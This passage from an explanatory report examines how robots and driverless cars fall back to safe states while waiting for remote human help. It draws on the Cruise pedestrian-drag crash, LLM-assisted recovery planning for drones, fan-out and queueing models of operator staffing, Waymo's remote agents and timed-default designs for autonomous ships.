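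A slower stop can also be dangerous. Someone may press the emergency button because the robot's hand is crushing their arm, and if the robot takes three seconds to kneel, the hand may keep pressing the whole time. Cutting the power would release the pressure sooner, but the robot might then fall on the person. A designer could have the arm go limp while the legs lower the body, but the controller would have to keep working during the emergency.

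Stopping a robot can also make it drop what it is holding. Brakes can keep an arm in position, but they don't maintain its grip. A vacuum gripper loses suction when its pump stops, and an electric gripper may loosen unless a spring or a self-locking gear holds it closed. A reserve vacuum tank might hold a sheet of glass for a few minutes, so someone would have to secure the glass within that time. A humanoid carrying the glass may fall with it even if the grip holds.

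Published standards for industrial robots do not yet fully cover robots that balance actively. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the main standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. The resulting draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of publication. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it would be finished in about mid-2028.

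The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, which would exclude a humanoid under continuous remote control but not one that walks by itself and occasionally asks for help.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath.

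Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and a consultancy, Exponent, analysed the technical cause. Cruise published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These are reasons to be cautious about its account of the companies' conduct. They matter less for the times and speeds below, which Exponent took mostly from the car's recordings.

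| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer away, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger an immediate stop |
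| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

Between its two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent calculated that to avoid the first impact, the car would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

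The car drove on because its software wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so the car made an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over, instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't count that as an acceptable place to stop because its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled.

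A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the drag. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. Her body's resistance eventually made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, without recognising that anyone was underneath.

Even a faster remote operator assigned to that one car could not have stopped the movement in time, because the car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds before it moved again. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one remote assistance operator saw the car "already pulling over to the side". The car needed a fallback behaviour that kept it in place until a person had looked at the scene.

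Cruise had designed the pullover to get its cars out of traffic after an incident, which is close to what Smith wants from a minimal risk condition. The crash doesn't refute his argument, but the right place to stop also depends on what has just happened. A car that has hit something that may be a person should usually stay where it is. A company that adopts this rule will sometimes block a lane because a car hit a traffic cone, and on a fast road the stopped car may itself be in danger. In a city at 25 miles per hour, these drawbacks seem minor compared with the risk of driving over someone.

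The crash also led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to suspend Cruise's permit for driverless operations on 24 October. The department accused the company of failing to disclose the pullover and the drag. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the drag, and that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly.

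### Keeping recovery plans open during a delay

Cruise's software committed the car to a movement at once. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a planner that, while waiting for an answer, avoids any movement that would rule out a recovery plan. The answer comes from a large language model, which reasons well about unusual scenes but takes seconds to respond.

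The method has two stages. A small, fast model compares each new observation with a store of ordinary ones and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. The alarm starts a slower model, which assesses whether the unusual observation is dangerous and, if so, picks one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field. While the slower model runs, the planner makes sure the robot can still carry out any of those options.

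To do this, the planner repeatedly computes a normal path and one recovery path for each option. Let *t* be the present step, *T* the number of steps it plans ahead, and *K* the most steps the slow model may take, with *K* smaller than *T*. Let xᵢ be the robot's predicted state on recovery path *i*, uᵢ the commands that produce it, and Rᵢ the safe region at its end. The main constraints are:

xᵢ(t + T + 1) ∈ Rᵢ for every option *i*

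uᵢ(s) = uⱼ(s) for all options *i* and *j*, and every step *s* from *t* to *t* + *K*

The first constraint requires every recovery path to end in its safe region. The second requires all the recovery paths to use the same commands until the slow model's time is up. The robot can then follow those commands without choosing a recovery path, and every path is still possible when the model's answer arrives. Another constraint requires the normal path to start with the same command as the recovery paths, so that the robot always has at least one recovery path available during normal operation.

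A fast drone soon flies past a landing site, so the planner generally has to reduce speed to keep every site within reach. Nobody has to program the robot separately to slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the problem has a solution at the start, the robot always stays within its safety limits and has at least one recovery option. They also prove that it reaches the region the slow model chose within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm. In the terms used for ships, the planner makes T_DL at least as long as *K*.

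The proof assumes that the slow model answers within *K* steps, that the robot moves as its equations predict, and that someone has supplied recovery regions where the robot can stay indefinitely. It does not show that the model picks the right option.

The researchers simulated a delivery drone with two emergency landing sites, a parking lot and an open field. The drone planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to respond. Across 500 scenarios, they measured how often the drone reached the site the model had chosen.

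| Planner | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery path only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Keeps a recovery path but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| Keeps the recovery paths open during the delay | 100% |

The jump from 23 to 100 per cent is strong evidence that the planner should account for the delay, at least in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the drone would be safe, because the model's choice could be wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 65 per cent of the dangerous cases when it answered immediately, and in 89 per cent when it took longer to reason step by step. Its rate of calling for a fallback in harmless cases was also higher when it reasoned, at 10 per cent compared with 6 per cent.

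When the researchers timed the models for their hardware tests, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a query, more than twelve times the limit set in the simulation. The older GPT-3.5, which they used on the real drone, took 3.1 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the comparison shows how much *K* matters. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres in 18.9 seconds, and a plan that covers only the next 4 seconds would run out long before then.

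The real drone had an option that could last much longer. It was supposed to land on a red box, but if something was wrong it could land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. It went to the blue box when another drone was on the red one, and to the holding zone when both were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

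False alarms like the keyboard could be frequent. In the text-based tests, the researchers set the threshold so that about one ordinary observation in twenty would trigger the alarm. At that rate, a drone that checks ten times a second would have a false alarm about every two seconds if the checks were independent, but successive camera images are similar, so the real rate would differ. A false alarm does not endanger the drone, but it can slow the drone down and uses up a query.

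Members of the same group have since tried to run the slow models before an emergency. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a vision-language model periodically look for possible refuges, such as empty flat roofs, during normal flight, and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers in advance, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system then marks places that resemble these dangers by quickly comparing text descriptions. When an alarm comes, the robot plans a path to a stored refuge without waiting for a slow model.

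In tests of telling safe descriptions from unsafe ones, the fast comparison's best version was right 97 per cent of the time for a boat and 90 per cent for both a road vehicle and a four-legged robot, averaged over safe and unsafe cases. The best slow models scored 83, 86 and 87 per cent respectively. However, the fast comparison's best result came from a different text model in each setting. The one that scored 97 per cent for the boat scored only 73 per cent for the four-legged robot, so a designer who had to choose one beforehand might do worse than with the slow models.

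Preparing in advance removes the delay, but the information may be out of date. A roof that was empty a minute ago may have people on it now, and Ganai and colleagues note that the vision-language model sometimes suggests places that are already near people or cars. The fast check along the path is meant to catch these cases. Once the robot reaches a refuge, it can wait there for a human.

A company could use the 2024 planner with a human in place of the language model, but it would need a value for *K*. If an operator may take 120 seconds to answer and the drone plans ten steps a second, the drone must keep its fallback options available for 1,200 steps, which in practice probably means hovering or landing. With a shared operator, queueing would sometimes delay an answer beyond *K* steps, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The robot would then need a default option, but Sinha and colleagues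 leave open whether the system could choose a fallback automatically when time runs out.

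## How many robots can one operator safely supervise?

Most research on this question starts from the operator's workload. The usual estimate, fan-out, depends on only two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long an operator must attend to the robot each time it needs help.

### Fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot with neglect time NT and interaction time IT goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's time:

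FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1.

A robot that runs for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help occupies its operator for one minute in 31, so the fan-out is 31.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this number as an upper bound, valid for identical robots with independent tasks. For a mixed team, they also require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to the others. Suppose three robots need 10 seconds of attention each and can run unattended for 60, 60 and 15 seconds. Together they would take up only about 69 per cent of the operator's time, but the team fails this requirement because the other two robots need 20 seconds of attention and the third can run unattended for only 15.

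Neglect time measures performance, and it ends when the robot's progress falls below a level the designer has chosen as acceptable. A robot that stops on an empty pavement reaches the end of its neglect time at once, though it could wait there safely for hours. A robot rolling towards a crossing it has misjudged still counts as performing well. Neglect time therefore determines how often a robot needs help, while the response deadline, T_DL, determines how long it can wait.

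*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, tested the idea a year later with simulated robots. They had found that neglect times measured in advance were too long, because people stepped in before a robot got stuck. So they measured activity time, which is how long a robot kept making progress after a command, until it stopped or received another. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average.

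| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% of the maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round, within its sensor range | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Changing how the robots behaved at an obstacle more than tripled fan-out, with the same people and the same controls. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the robots that stop at obstacles, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, which means an operator could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

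However, a higher fan-out does not always mean more work done. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives 7.6 for the slow robots and 8.0 for the fast ones, so the operator covered no more ground with the slow robots, even though almost three times as many were moving. The experiment also left out danger, because its robots never crashed. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that real robots do crash, and that people leave a robot alone for less time when they trust it less.

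### Waiting times

Fan-out assumes that the operator turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. They added a waiting time, WT, made up of the time a robot spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs anything:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

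If the robot with a fan-out of 31 also waits a minute each time, the estimate falls to 30 ÷ 2 + 1 = 16.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds for the operator to notice a problem. Waits for the operator to notice made up between 63 and 72 per cent of all waiting time. After selecting a drone, operators took another 82 seconds on average to send it a solution. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the operator's planning software.

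The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This reduced the work, but an operator who was busy with another drone for those 30 seconds lost the chance to stop a wrong attack. The software that recommended changes to the schedule did worst. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention.

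Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the wait times would not match those in a real mission. The large share of unnoticed problems is the more useful finding. A robotaxi that sends a request avoids much of this wait if it recognises that it needs help.

The revised formula has a flaw when used to judge safety, and more data would not fix it. The formula lowers the fan-out by the same amount for every minute a robot waits, whether in a fenced yard or on a railway line.

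### Experiments in which a late operator loses robots

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* describes one of the few experiments that penalized lateness. Crandall and Cummings (2007) asked 12 people to send teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

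People collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but not beyond that. They also lost clearly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If losing a robot took ten points off the score instead of one, the best team would presumably be smaller, as it would for a company whose robots can injure people.

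*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar study with 16 people. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while robot losses kept rising with team size. Someone with eight robots could have left two outside and done as well as with six, but only three people did so. The others sent in too many and spent the last minute ordering robots out empty-handed, some too late. Operators are apparently poor judges of how many robots they can handle, so a company should not let them set the staffing ratio.

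Crandall and Cummings also checked four ways of predicting fan-out against the result of four to six, and none was reliable. The original formula gave a higher answer the more robots people had during the measurement, because neglect time also changed. People with two robots intervened early, which shortened neglect times, while people with eight let each robot run until it reached its goal. Adding waiting times made the predictions more consistent but too low.

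In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the two times diverge. If each interaction takes 1 minute and the operator leaves a robot alone for 10 minutes when it could run for 30, a simple calculation gives 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 robots instead of 31. In their study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed that the new model was more accurate in a different task.

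*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands let one person run more robots, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it, which is a poor trade when a robot that needs help is blocking an ambulance.

### Adding the deadline

All these models estimate how many robots an operator can keep working. To find how many the operator can keep safe, a planner must limit how often an answer comes too late. Let D be the longest harmless wait in the queue:

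D = T_DL − the time the operator needs to understand the scene and act.

The share of requests that wait longer than D must stay below a chosen limit. If D is negative, no staffing ratio meets this condition, because even an operator supervising only one robot would answer too late.

For example, suppose each robot runs for an average of 30 minutes between requests, and each request takes an average of one minute to handle. Both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. Operators answer requests in the order they arrive, and at most one request in 100 may wait longer than D.

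The simplest case is one operator and two robots. When the first robot sends a request, the operator is already busy with the second with probability 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. If handling times are exponential, the time left on the second robot's request has the same distribution as the handling time of a new request, so it exceeds 10 seconds with probability 85 per cent. The first robot therefore waits longer than 10 seconds in 2.7 per cent of cases. This is too often, so one operator can serve only one robot if D is 10 seconds. A second robot becomes acceptable when D reaches about 70 seconds.

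With more robots, a request may find several others ahead of it. If it finds *k*, counting the one in progress, it waits for *k* handling times. With D in minutes, the chance that they add up to more than D is

e^(−D) × (1 + D + D²/2! + … + D^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

Weighting this by the probability of finding *k* requests ahead gives the share that wait too long. When D is two minutes, the share is 0.93 per cent with three robots and 1.48 per cent with four, so the limit is three. When D is 10 minutes, it is 0.91 per cent with 23 robots and 1.22 per cent with 24, so the limit is 23.

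Fan-out is 31 robots in every case. With 31 robots, the operator would be busy 89 per cent of the time, and a request would wait four minutes on average. About 62 per cent of requests would wait longer than two minutes and 8 per cent longer than ten.

### One operator or a shared pool

Companies seldom assign a fixed group of robots to each operator. More often, any free operator takes the next request, as in a call centre. Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. It gives the probability C that a new request finds every operator busy:

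C = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A).

N is the number of operators on duty, and A is the number of requests that arrive during an average handling time. If handling takes one minute on average, the chance that a request waits longer than D minutes is C × e^(−(N − A)D).

A fleet of 150 of the same robots sends about five requests a minute, so A is 5. Five operators would have no slack, and the deadline determines how many more are needed.

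| Longest harmless wait, D | Robots one operator can serve alone | Operators a pool needs for 150 robots | Robots per operator in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 23 | 6 | 25 |

For a lone operator, a fallback behaviour that extends D from 10 seconds to 10 minutes multiplies the safe number of robots by 23. In the pool, the same improvement cuts the number of operators needed from eleven to six. That is worthwhile, but it less than doubles the number of robots per operator.

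A robot whose only operator is busy must wait for that person to finish, which may take several minutes. When seven operators share the work, any of them can take the request. Even if all seven are busy, one finishes every 8.6 seconds on average, so a request seldom waits long.

A company with short deadlines should therefore pool its operators before it does anything else. But operators may need to know a city's roads, speak the passengers' language or have training on one type of robot, and each of these requirements splits the pool into smaller ones. The table treats the time to understand and act as a fixed allowance. If that time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, about one request in 20 takes more than three minutes, so a planner who subtracts only the mean from T_DL will have too many late answers.

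### When waiting causes more requests

The pool does well because the requests are independent. That assumption fails when a waiting robot causes others to ask for help, for instance by blocking their way.

Suppose each waiting robot causes *b* further requests a minute. If the average wait is W minutes, each request adds about *b*W more, each of those adds another *b*W, and the total is the original number divided by (1 − *b*W). If a waiting robot causes one extra request every ten minutes, *b* is 0.1. An average wait of two minutes then raises the number of requests by a quarter, and a wait of five minutes doubles it. At ten minutes, *b*W reaches 1 and the total grows without limit.

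The queue gets out of control well before then, because the operators run out of capacity. Seven operators can handle seven requests a minute. If five arrive regardless of how many robots are waiting, 20 waiting robots use up the remaining capacity by adding two more a minute. With more than 20 waiting, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and the queue tends to keep growing.

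| Operators for 150 robots | Time busy, without extra requests | Waiting robots at which the queue starts to feed itself | A new request's wait at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 10 | 1 min 40 s |
| 7 | 71% | 20 | 2 min 51 s |
| 11 | 45% | 60 | 5 min 27 s |

A seventh operator would greatly reduce the risk of a runaway queue, although six looked sufficient when each robot could safely wait 10 minutes. With six operators, ten or more robots would be waiting about 9 per cent of the time, even without extra requests. With *b* at 0.1, a queue that long would soon generate enough extra requests to keep growing. With seven operators, 20 or more robots would be waiting only about 0.04 per cent of the time.

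This is why fallback behaviour still matters in a large pool. A robot that pulls off the road before it asks for help causes few further requests. One that stops in a narrow lane may cause many, even if it could safely stand there for ten minutes. The robots' behaviour while they wait determines *b*, and a planner who looks only at T_DL will miss this effect.

Requests also stop being independent when they share a cause, such as the power cut in San Francisco. If all 150 robots ask at once and each answer takes exactly one minute, the pool needs 150 operators to start on every request within 10 seconds. It needs 50 to start within two minutes, since each person can begin three requests in that time, and 14 to start within ten minutes. The longest harmless wait therefore changes the pool's staffing by a factor of more than ten in an emergency, compared with less than two on an ordinary day.

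A company would not keep 50 people on duty for a fleet that normally needs seven. It can instead ask other staff to help, accept that some answers will be late, or give the robots a fallback behaviour that stays safe for the roughly 20 minutes seven people need to work through 150 requests.

### What published staffing models assume about delay

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model staffing for a kind of help they call look-ahead assistance, in which requests arrive in batches. A car that expects trouble sends its current state to the support centre, where software simulates many ways the scene might develop. A different person judges each simulated scene, for example by drawing a path for the car to follow. The car receives all the answers before it reaches the uncertain spot and uses the one that fits what it finds there.

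One car therefore occupies many operators at once. Larger batches make the car safer, because they cover more possible futures or let several people judge the same scene, but they need more staff. Daw and colleagues prove that when the batches and the number of operators are both large, the queue behaves like the water level behind a dam, which jumps when a batch arrives and then drains. They use this to calculate how often the work will exceed the centre's capacity, and choose enough operators to keep that rare.

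This criterion effectively counts any shortage of operators as a failure, even if the car has time to spare. That is sensible for a car that keeps moving towards the scene, but too strict for one that could slow down. Suppose a car sends 20 scenes and each takes 10 seconds to judge. If the car arrives in 30 seconds, each person can judge three scenes, so the batch needs seven people. If the car slows down and arrives in 60 seconds, four are enough.

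Daw and colleagues conclude that remote centres are already much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. That seems right, since a safety driver is paid for every hour the car is on the road and most cars rarely need help. But this doesn't establish how many cars one operator can safely supervise, because sharing an operator among almost any number of cars is cheaper than employing one person per car.

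Goodall calculated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough for the whole United States. He assumed that automated cars did all the driving, that each car needed help once every 397 hours, and that each case took five minutes. With about 12 million cars on the road at a time, there would be more than 600 cars for each operator employed.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 397 hours, which is the average time between disengagements of automated driving in Waymo's cars in California in 2018. A disengagement is different from a request for advice, which a car may send while it continues to drive itself. If each car asked for help once every 397 hours, Waymo's present fleet of 3,000 would send seven or eight requests an hour even if every car were always on the road, too few to keep one person busy. Unless nearly all of Waymo's 70 agents are idle, its cars must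 ask for help far more often than that, or each request must take much longer to handle than the estimate assumes.

The Erlang C formula, as Goodall states it, gives the probability that a request must wait at all. Alone, it doesn't distinguish a one-second wait from a one-hour wait. It also assumes that requests are independent, which would not hold in Goodall's example, where the authorities shut down travel in Boston and all 147,000 cars on its roads need a remote driver. There would be almost eight cars for each of the 19,072 operators in the entire national workforce. Even if every operator were on duty, at five minutes per car each would have nearly 40 minutes of work. Because operators work in shifts, far fewer would be available.

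### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per agent is the best available evidence of how one large company staffs remote assistance, but the ratio depends on what is counted.

| What is counted | Cars per agent |
|---|---|
| All cars, agents on duty | 43 |
| Half the cars on the road, agents on duty | 21 |
| All cars, agents employed | About 10 |

The second row is an illustration, since the share of Waymo's fleet on the road varies through the day. The third assumes 40-hour weeks, so filling one position for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people before holidays and sick leave, and 70 positions need about 294. None of the rows includes the staff who talk to passengers, answer calls from firefighters or fetch stranded cars.

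The ratio is also a poor guide to how long the cars wait. If each answer takes one minute and agents are busy 70 per cent of the time, 70 agents can handle 49 requests a minute, or about one an hour from each of 3,000 cars. If each answer takes five minutes, they can handle one from each car about every five hours. Without Waymo's request rates and queueing times, an outsider cannot tell how much spare capacity 43 cars per agent leaves.

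The same agents would have much less spare capacity in a sudden surge. Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the San Francisco blackout. If that many cars requested help at once and each request took a minute to answer, 70 agents would need about 12 minutes to answer them all, provided that no car sent a second request and no requests came from other cities.

### Where workload sets the limit first

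The arithmetic so far assumes that operators work equally well however busy they are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

A workload limit of 70 per cent would change the earlier results only where deadlines are long. The lone operator with 23 robots is busy almost exactly 70 per cent of the time. If the robots could wait an hour instead of ten minutes, the operator could meet the deadline with more of them but would exceed the workload limit. In the pool, six operators can meet the ten-minute deadline, but they are busy 83 per cent of the time. Seven are busy 71 per cent of the time, so the workload limit would require a seventh person and perhaps an eighth. With a D of 10 seconds, the eleven operators are busy less than half the time, so the deadline determines how many are needed.

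Longer deadlines therefore bring diminishing returns. A better fallback behaviour lets a company add robots up to a point, after which it can add more only if the robots request help less often or the operators need less time for each request.

The operator spends part of that time understanding the situation. Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into four steps: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling or learning its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. Only the last step shows up as mouse clicks, and in their experience it was a minor part of the interaction when people ran several robots. The first two steps also take longer as the number of robots grows, so adding robots can increase the interaction time, which the original formula treats as fixed.

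Crandall and colleagues observed part of this delay in their 2005 study. When people turned back to a neglected robot, their commands took some time to improve its performance, and the researchers counted this lag as time lost to switching attention.

Estimates of how long a person needs to take over vary widely for the same reason, from the seven seconds that the ship researchers cite for car drivers to the two minutes they allow a busy control-room operator. A driver in the seat has been present as the situation developed, while a remote assistant may be looking at an unfamiliar street in another country, a moment after dealing with a different car. A planner should therefore measure this time with real operators during a busy shift, because figures from drivers would make D look longer than it is.

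Busy operators may also make worse choices without becoming slower, so handling times alone can miss the problem. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But as the team grew, people less often attended to the robot estimated to be the best choice at that moment.

Software could choose which robot the operator attends to next, but the 2011 study by Crandall and colleagues found that calculating the best order and imposing it on operators was not enough. Small changes in conditions could make the calculation wrong. They recommend that software guide operators but leave them free to use their own judgement.

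Pressure to answer quickly can cause errors. In the example with 150 robots and seven operators, about 0.6 per cent of requests, or roughly two an hour, wait longer than two minutes. If a manager told operators to work faster and the share of wrong answers rose from one per cent to two, the company would avoid at most two late answers an hour but get three more wrong ones.

Wrong answers may also do more harm than delays. Fallback behaviour protects a robot while it waits, but a robot that has received an answer may act on it at once. The Waymo car that passed a school bus's extended stop sign, for example, had relied on a wrong answer. Such errors can come from haste, a poor camera view or misjudgement, and extra staff would help mainly with haste. The remaining protection is the car's ability to reject a wrong answer, which in this case would have required it to recognise the stop sign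 it had needed help with.

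## Can waiting be made safer by design or by rule?

A company can reduce late answers without hiring anyone by giving its machines more time to wait safely or by having them ask for help less often. Each of these designs has drawbacks, often for other road users. Regulators can require some of these designs, or limit delays or staffing directly. California's legislature spent much of 2026 debating which of these to do.

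### Gaining time

The simplest way to gain time is to request help earlier. The delivery robot that had 30 seconds when it requested help 45 metres before a crossing would have 60 if it did so at 90 metres. But it would also send more requests, because its view of the crossing is worse from farther away and some of the problems it reports would have gone away by themselves. In the earlier example of 150 robots, the pool needed eleven operators when the longest harmless wait was 10 seconds. If requesting help earlier raised that limit to a minute but produced 40 per cent more requests, the pool would still need eleven.

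Slowing down also gives the human more time, since halving the speed doubles the time to reach a fixed point, but it puts the traffic behind at risk. *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation for California legislators, cites research in which 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show how many of those cars were slowing because their software was unsure, but a car that brakes for no visible reason is presumably more likely to be hit.

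A car that waits out of traffic may be able to wait for hours instead of minutes. But it must pull over without help, as the Cruise car was doing when it dragged a pedestrian, and it needs somewhere to stop. Early drafts of the California bill, SB 1246, listed places that a driverless car must not obstruct for long, including travel lanes, junctions, crosswalks, bus and bicycle lanes, emergency routes, disabled parking spaces and fire hydrants. On a crowded street that leaves little kerb space, and hundreds of cars looking for it at once would soon fill it.

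A machine can also leave, or call for help, before conditions around it worsen. *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) describes an autonomous ship that does this in stages. In normal conditions the ship sails by itself. When wind, fog, current or another measured value passes a set limit, it asks the control centre for assistance, and if conditions get worse, it calls for an operator to take direct control. If a deadline passes or the centre cannot take over, the ship goes to a safe state by itself. The operator therefore learns of the problem while the ship still has several options.

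In Braga and Fjørtoft's example, the operator has up to 20 seconds to respond in normal conditions, with a deadline of 30 seconds, and up to 15 seconds after the first warning, with a deadline of 25. These numbers are illustrative, and the formulas set a maximum for the deadline when safety requires a minimum. The method also produces false alarms, because gusty weather could push a ship back and forth across a limit all day, and the system would call the operator each time. A robotaxi company that withdrew its cars at the first sign of trouble would lose fares, and the departing cars would add to the traffic.

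### Acting without an answer

A machine can also wait for a set time and then act by default. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) proposes a screen that shows an operator what the ship's software has detected, what it plans to do, and how much time remains before it acts. The operator can override the plan, pick an alternative with a click, or let the countdown finish. The countdown gives the wait a known end, as an "expect further clearance" time does for an airline crew.

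The default has to suit the whole situation, which designers cannot always foresee. Porathe's example is the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. Sensors had detected too little lubricating oil, and an automatic safety function shut down the diesel generators to protect them. The ship came within ten minutes and one ship's length of running aground. The crew restarted the generators after about half an hour.

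Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report appeared, thinks the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. The system shut down the engines without giving the crew a choice, so a slow human response was not the problem. But a timed default could fail in the same way if its designer considered the risk of damaging the engines but not the risk of hitting the rocks.

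A robotaxi at a dark traffic signal could be set to cross after, say, two minutes without a reply. This would have cleared many junctions in San Francisco, but it would also have removed the human check when the assistants were busiest. If 829 cars had asked at once and each answer took a minute, 70 assistants could have answered 140 of them in two minutes, and the other 689 would have crossed unchecked. A company that considers crossing safe after two minutes has to explain why it was not safe at the start. It may have a good explanation if the car spends the two minutes watching how other drivers take turns. Otherwise, pulling over is a better default.

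Porathe also suggests telling the machine how long the human is likely to take. Each operator would have a readiness level with a maximum response time, and the ship would adapt its behaviour to that time. A company could do the same with its queue. If the current wait were five minutes, a car could look for a place to park before sending its request, and if it were ten seconds, the car could send it from the lane. The estimated wait would need to be accurate, but it would be least accurate at the start of a surge, when requests rise faster than the system can measure them.

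### Choosing which request to answer first

Sorting requests by deadline takes little effort and helps even when the number of operators stays the same. Suppose one operator receives three requests together, and each takes a minute to answer. The first comes from a car parked at the kerb that can wait an hour, the second from a car in a traffic lane that can wait three minutes, and the third from a car outside a fire station that can wait one minute. If the operator takes them in order of arrival, the car at the fire station gets its answer two minutes late. If the operator sorts them by deadline, all three answers arrive in time.

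Sorting requests by deadline can fail when there is more work than the operator can finish on time. Suppose one request takes three minutes and is due in three, while two others take a minute each and are due in three and a half. An operator who starts with the earliest deadline finishes the long request on time and both short ones late. Starting with the short ones would make only the long one late. During a surge, the software therefore needs to account for how long each answer takes and how much harm a late one would do.

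The company also needs to know how long each request can wait. A car cannot detect that the ambulance behind it has a patient aboard, so the company may learn this only when the crew calls. An emergency line that someone answers quickly therefore helps the company decide which requests to handle first, as well as move the car.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

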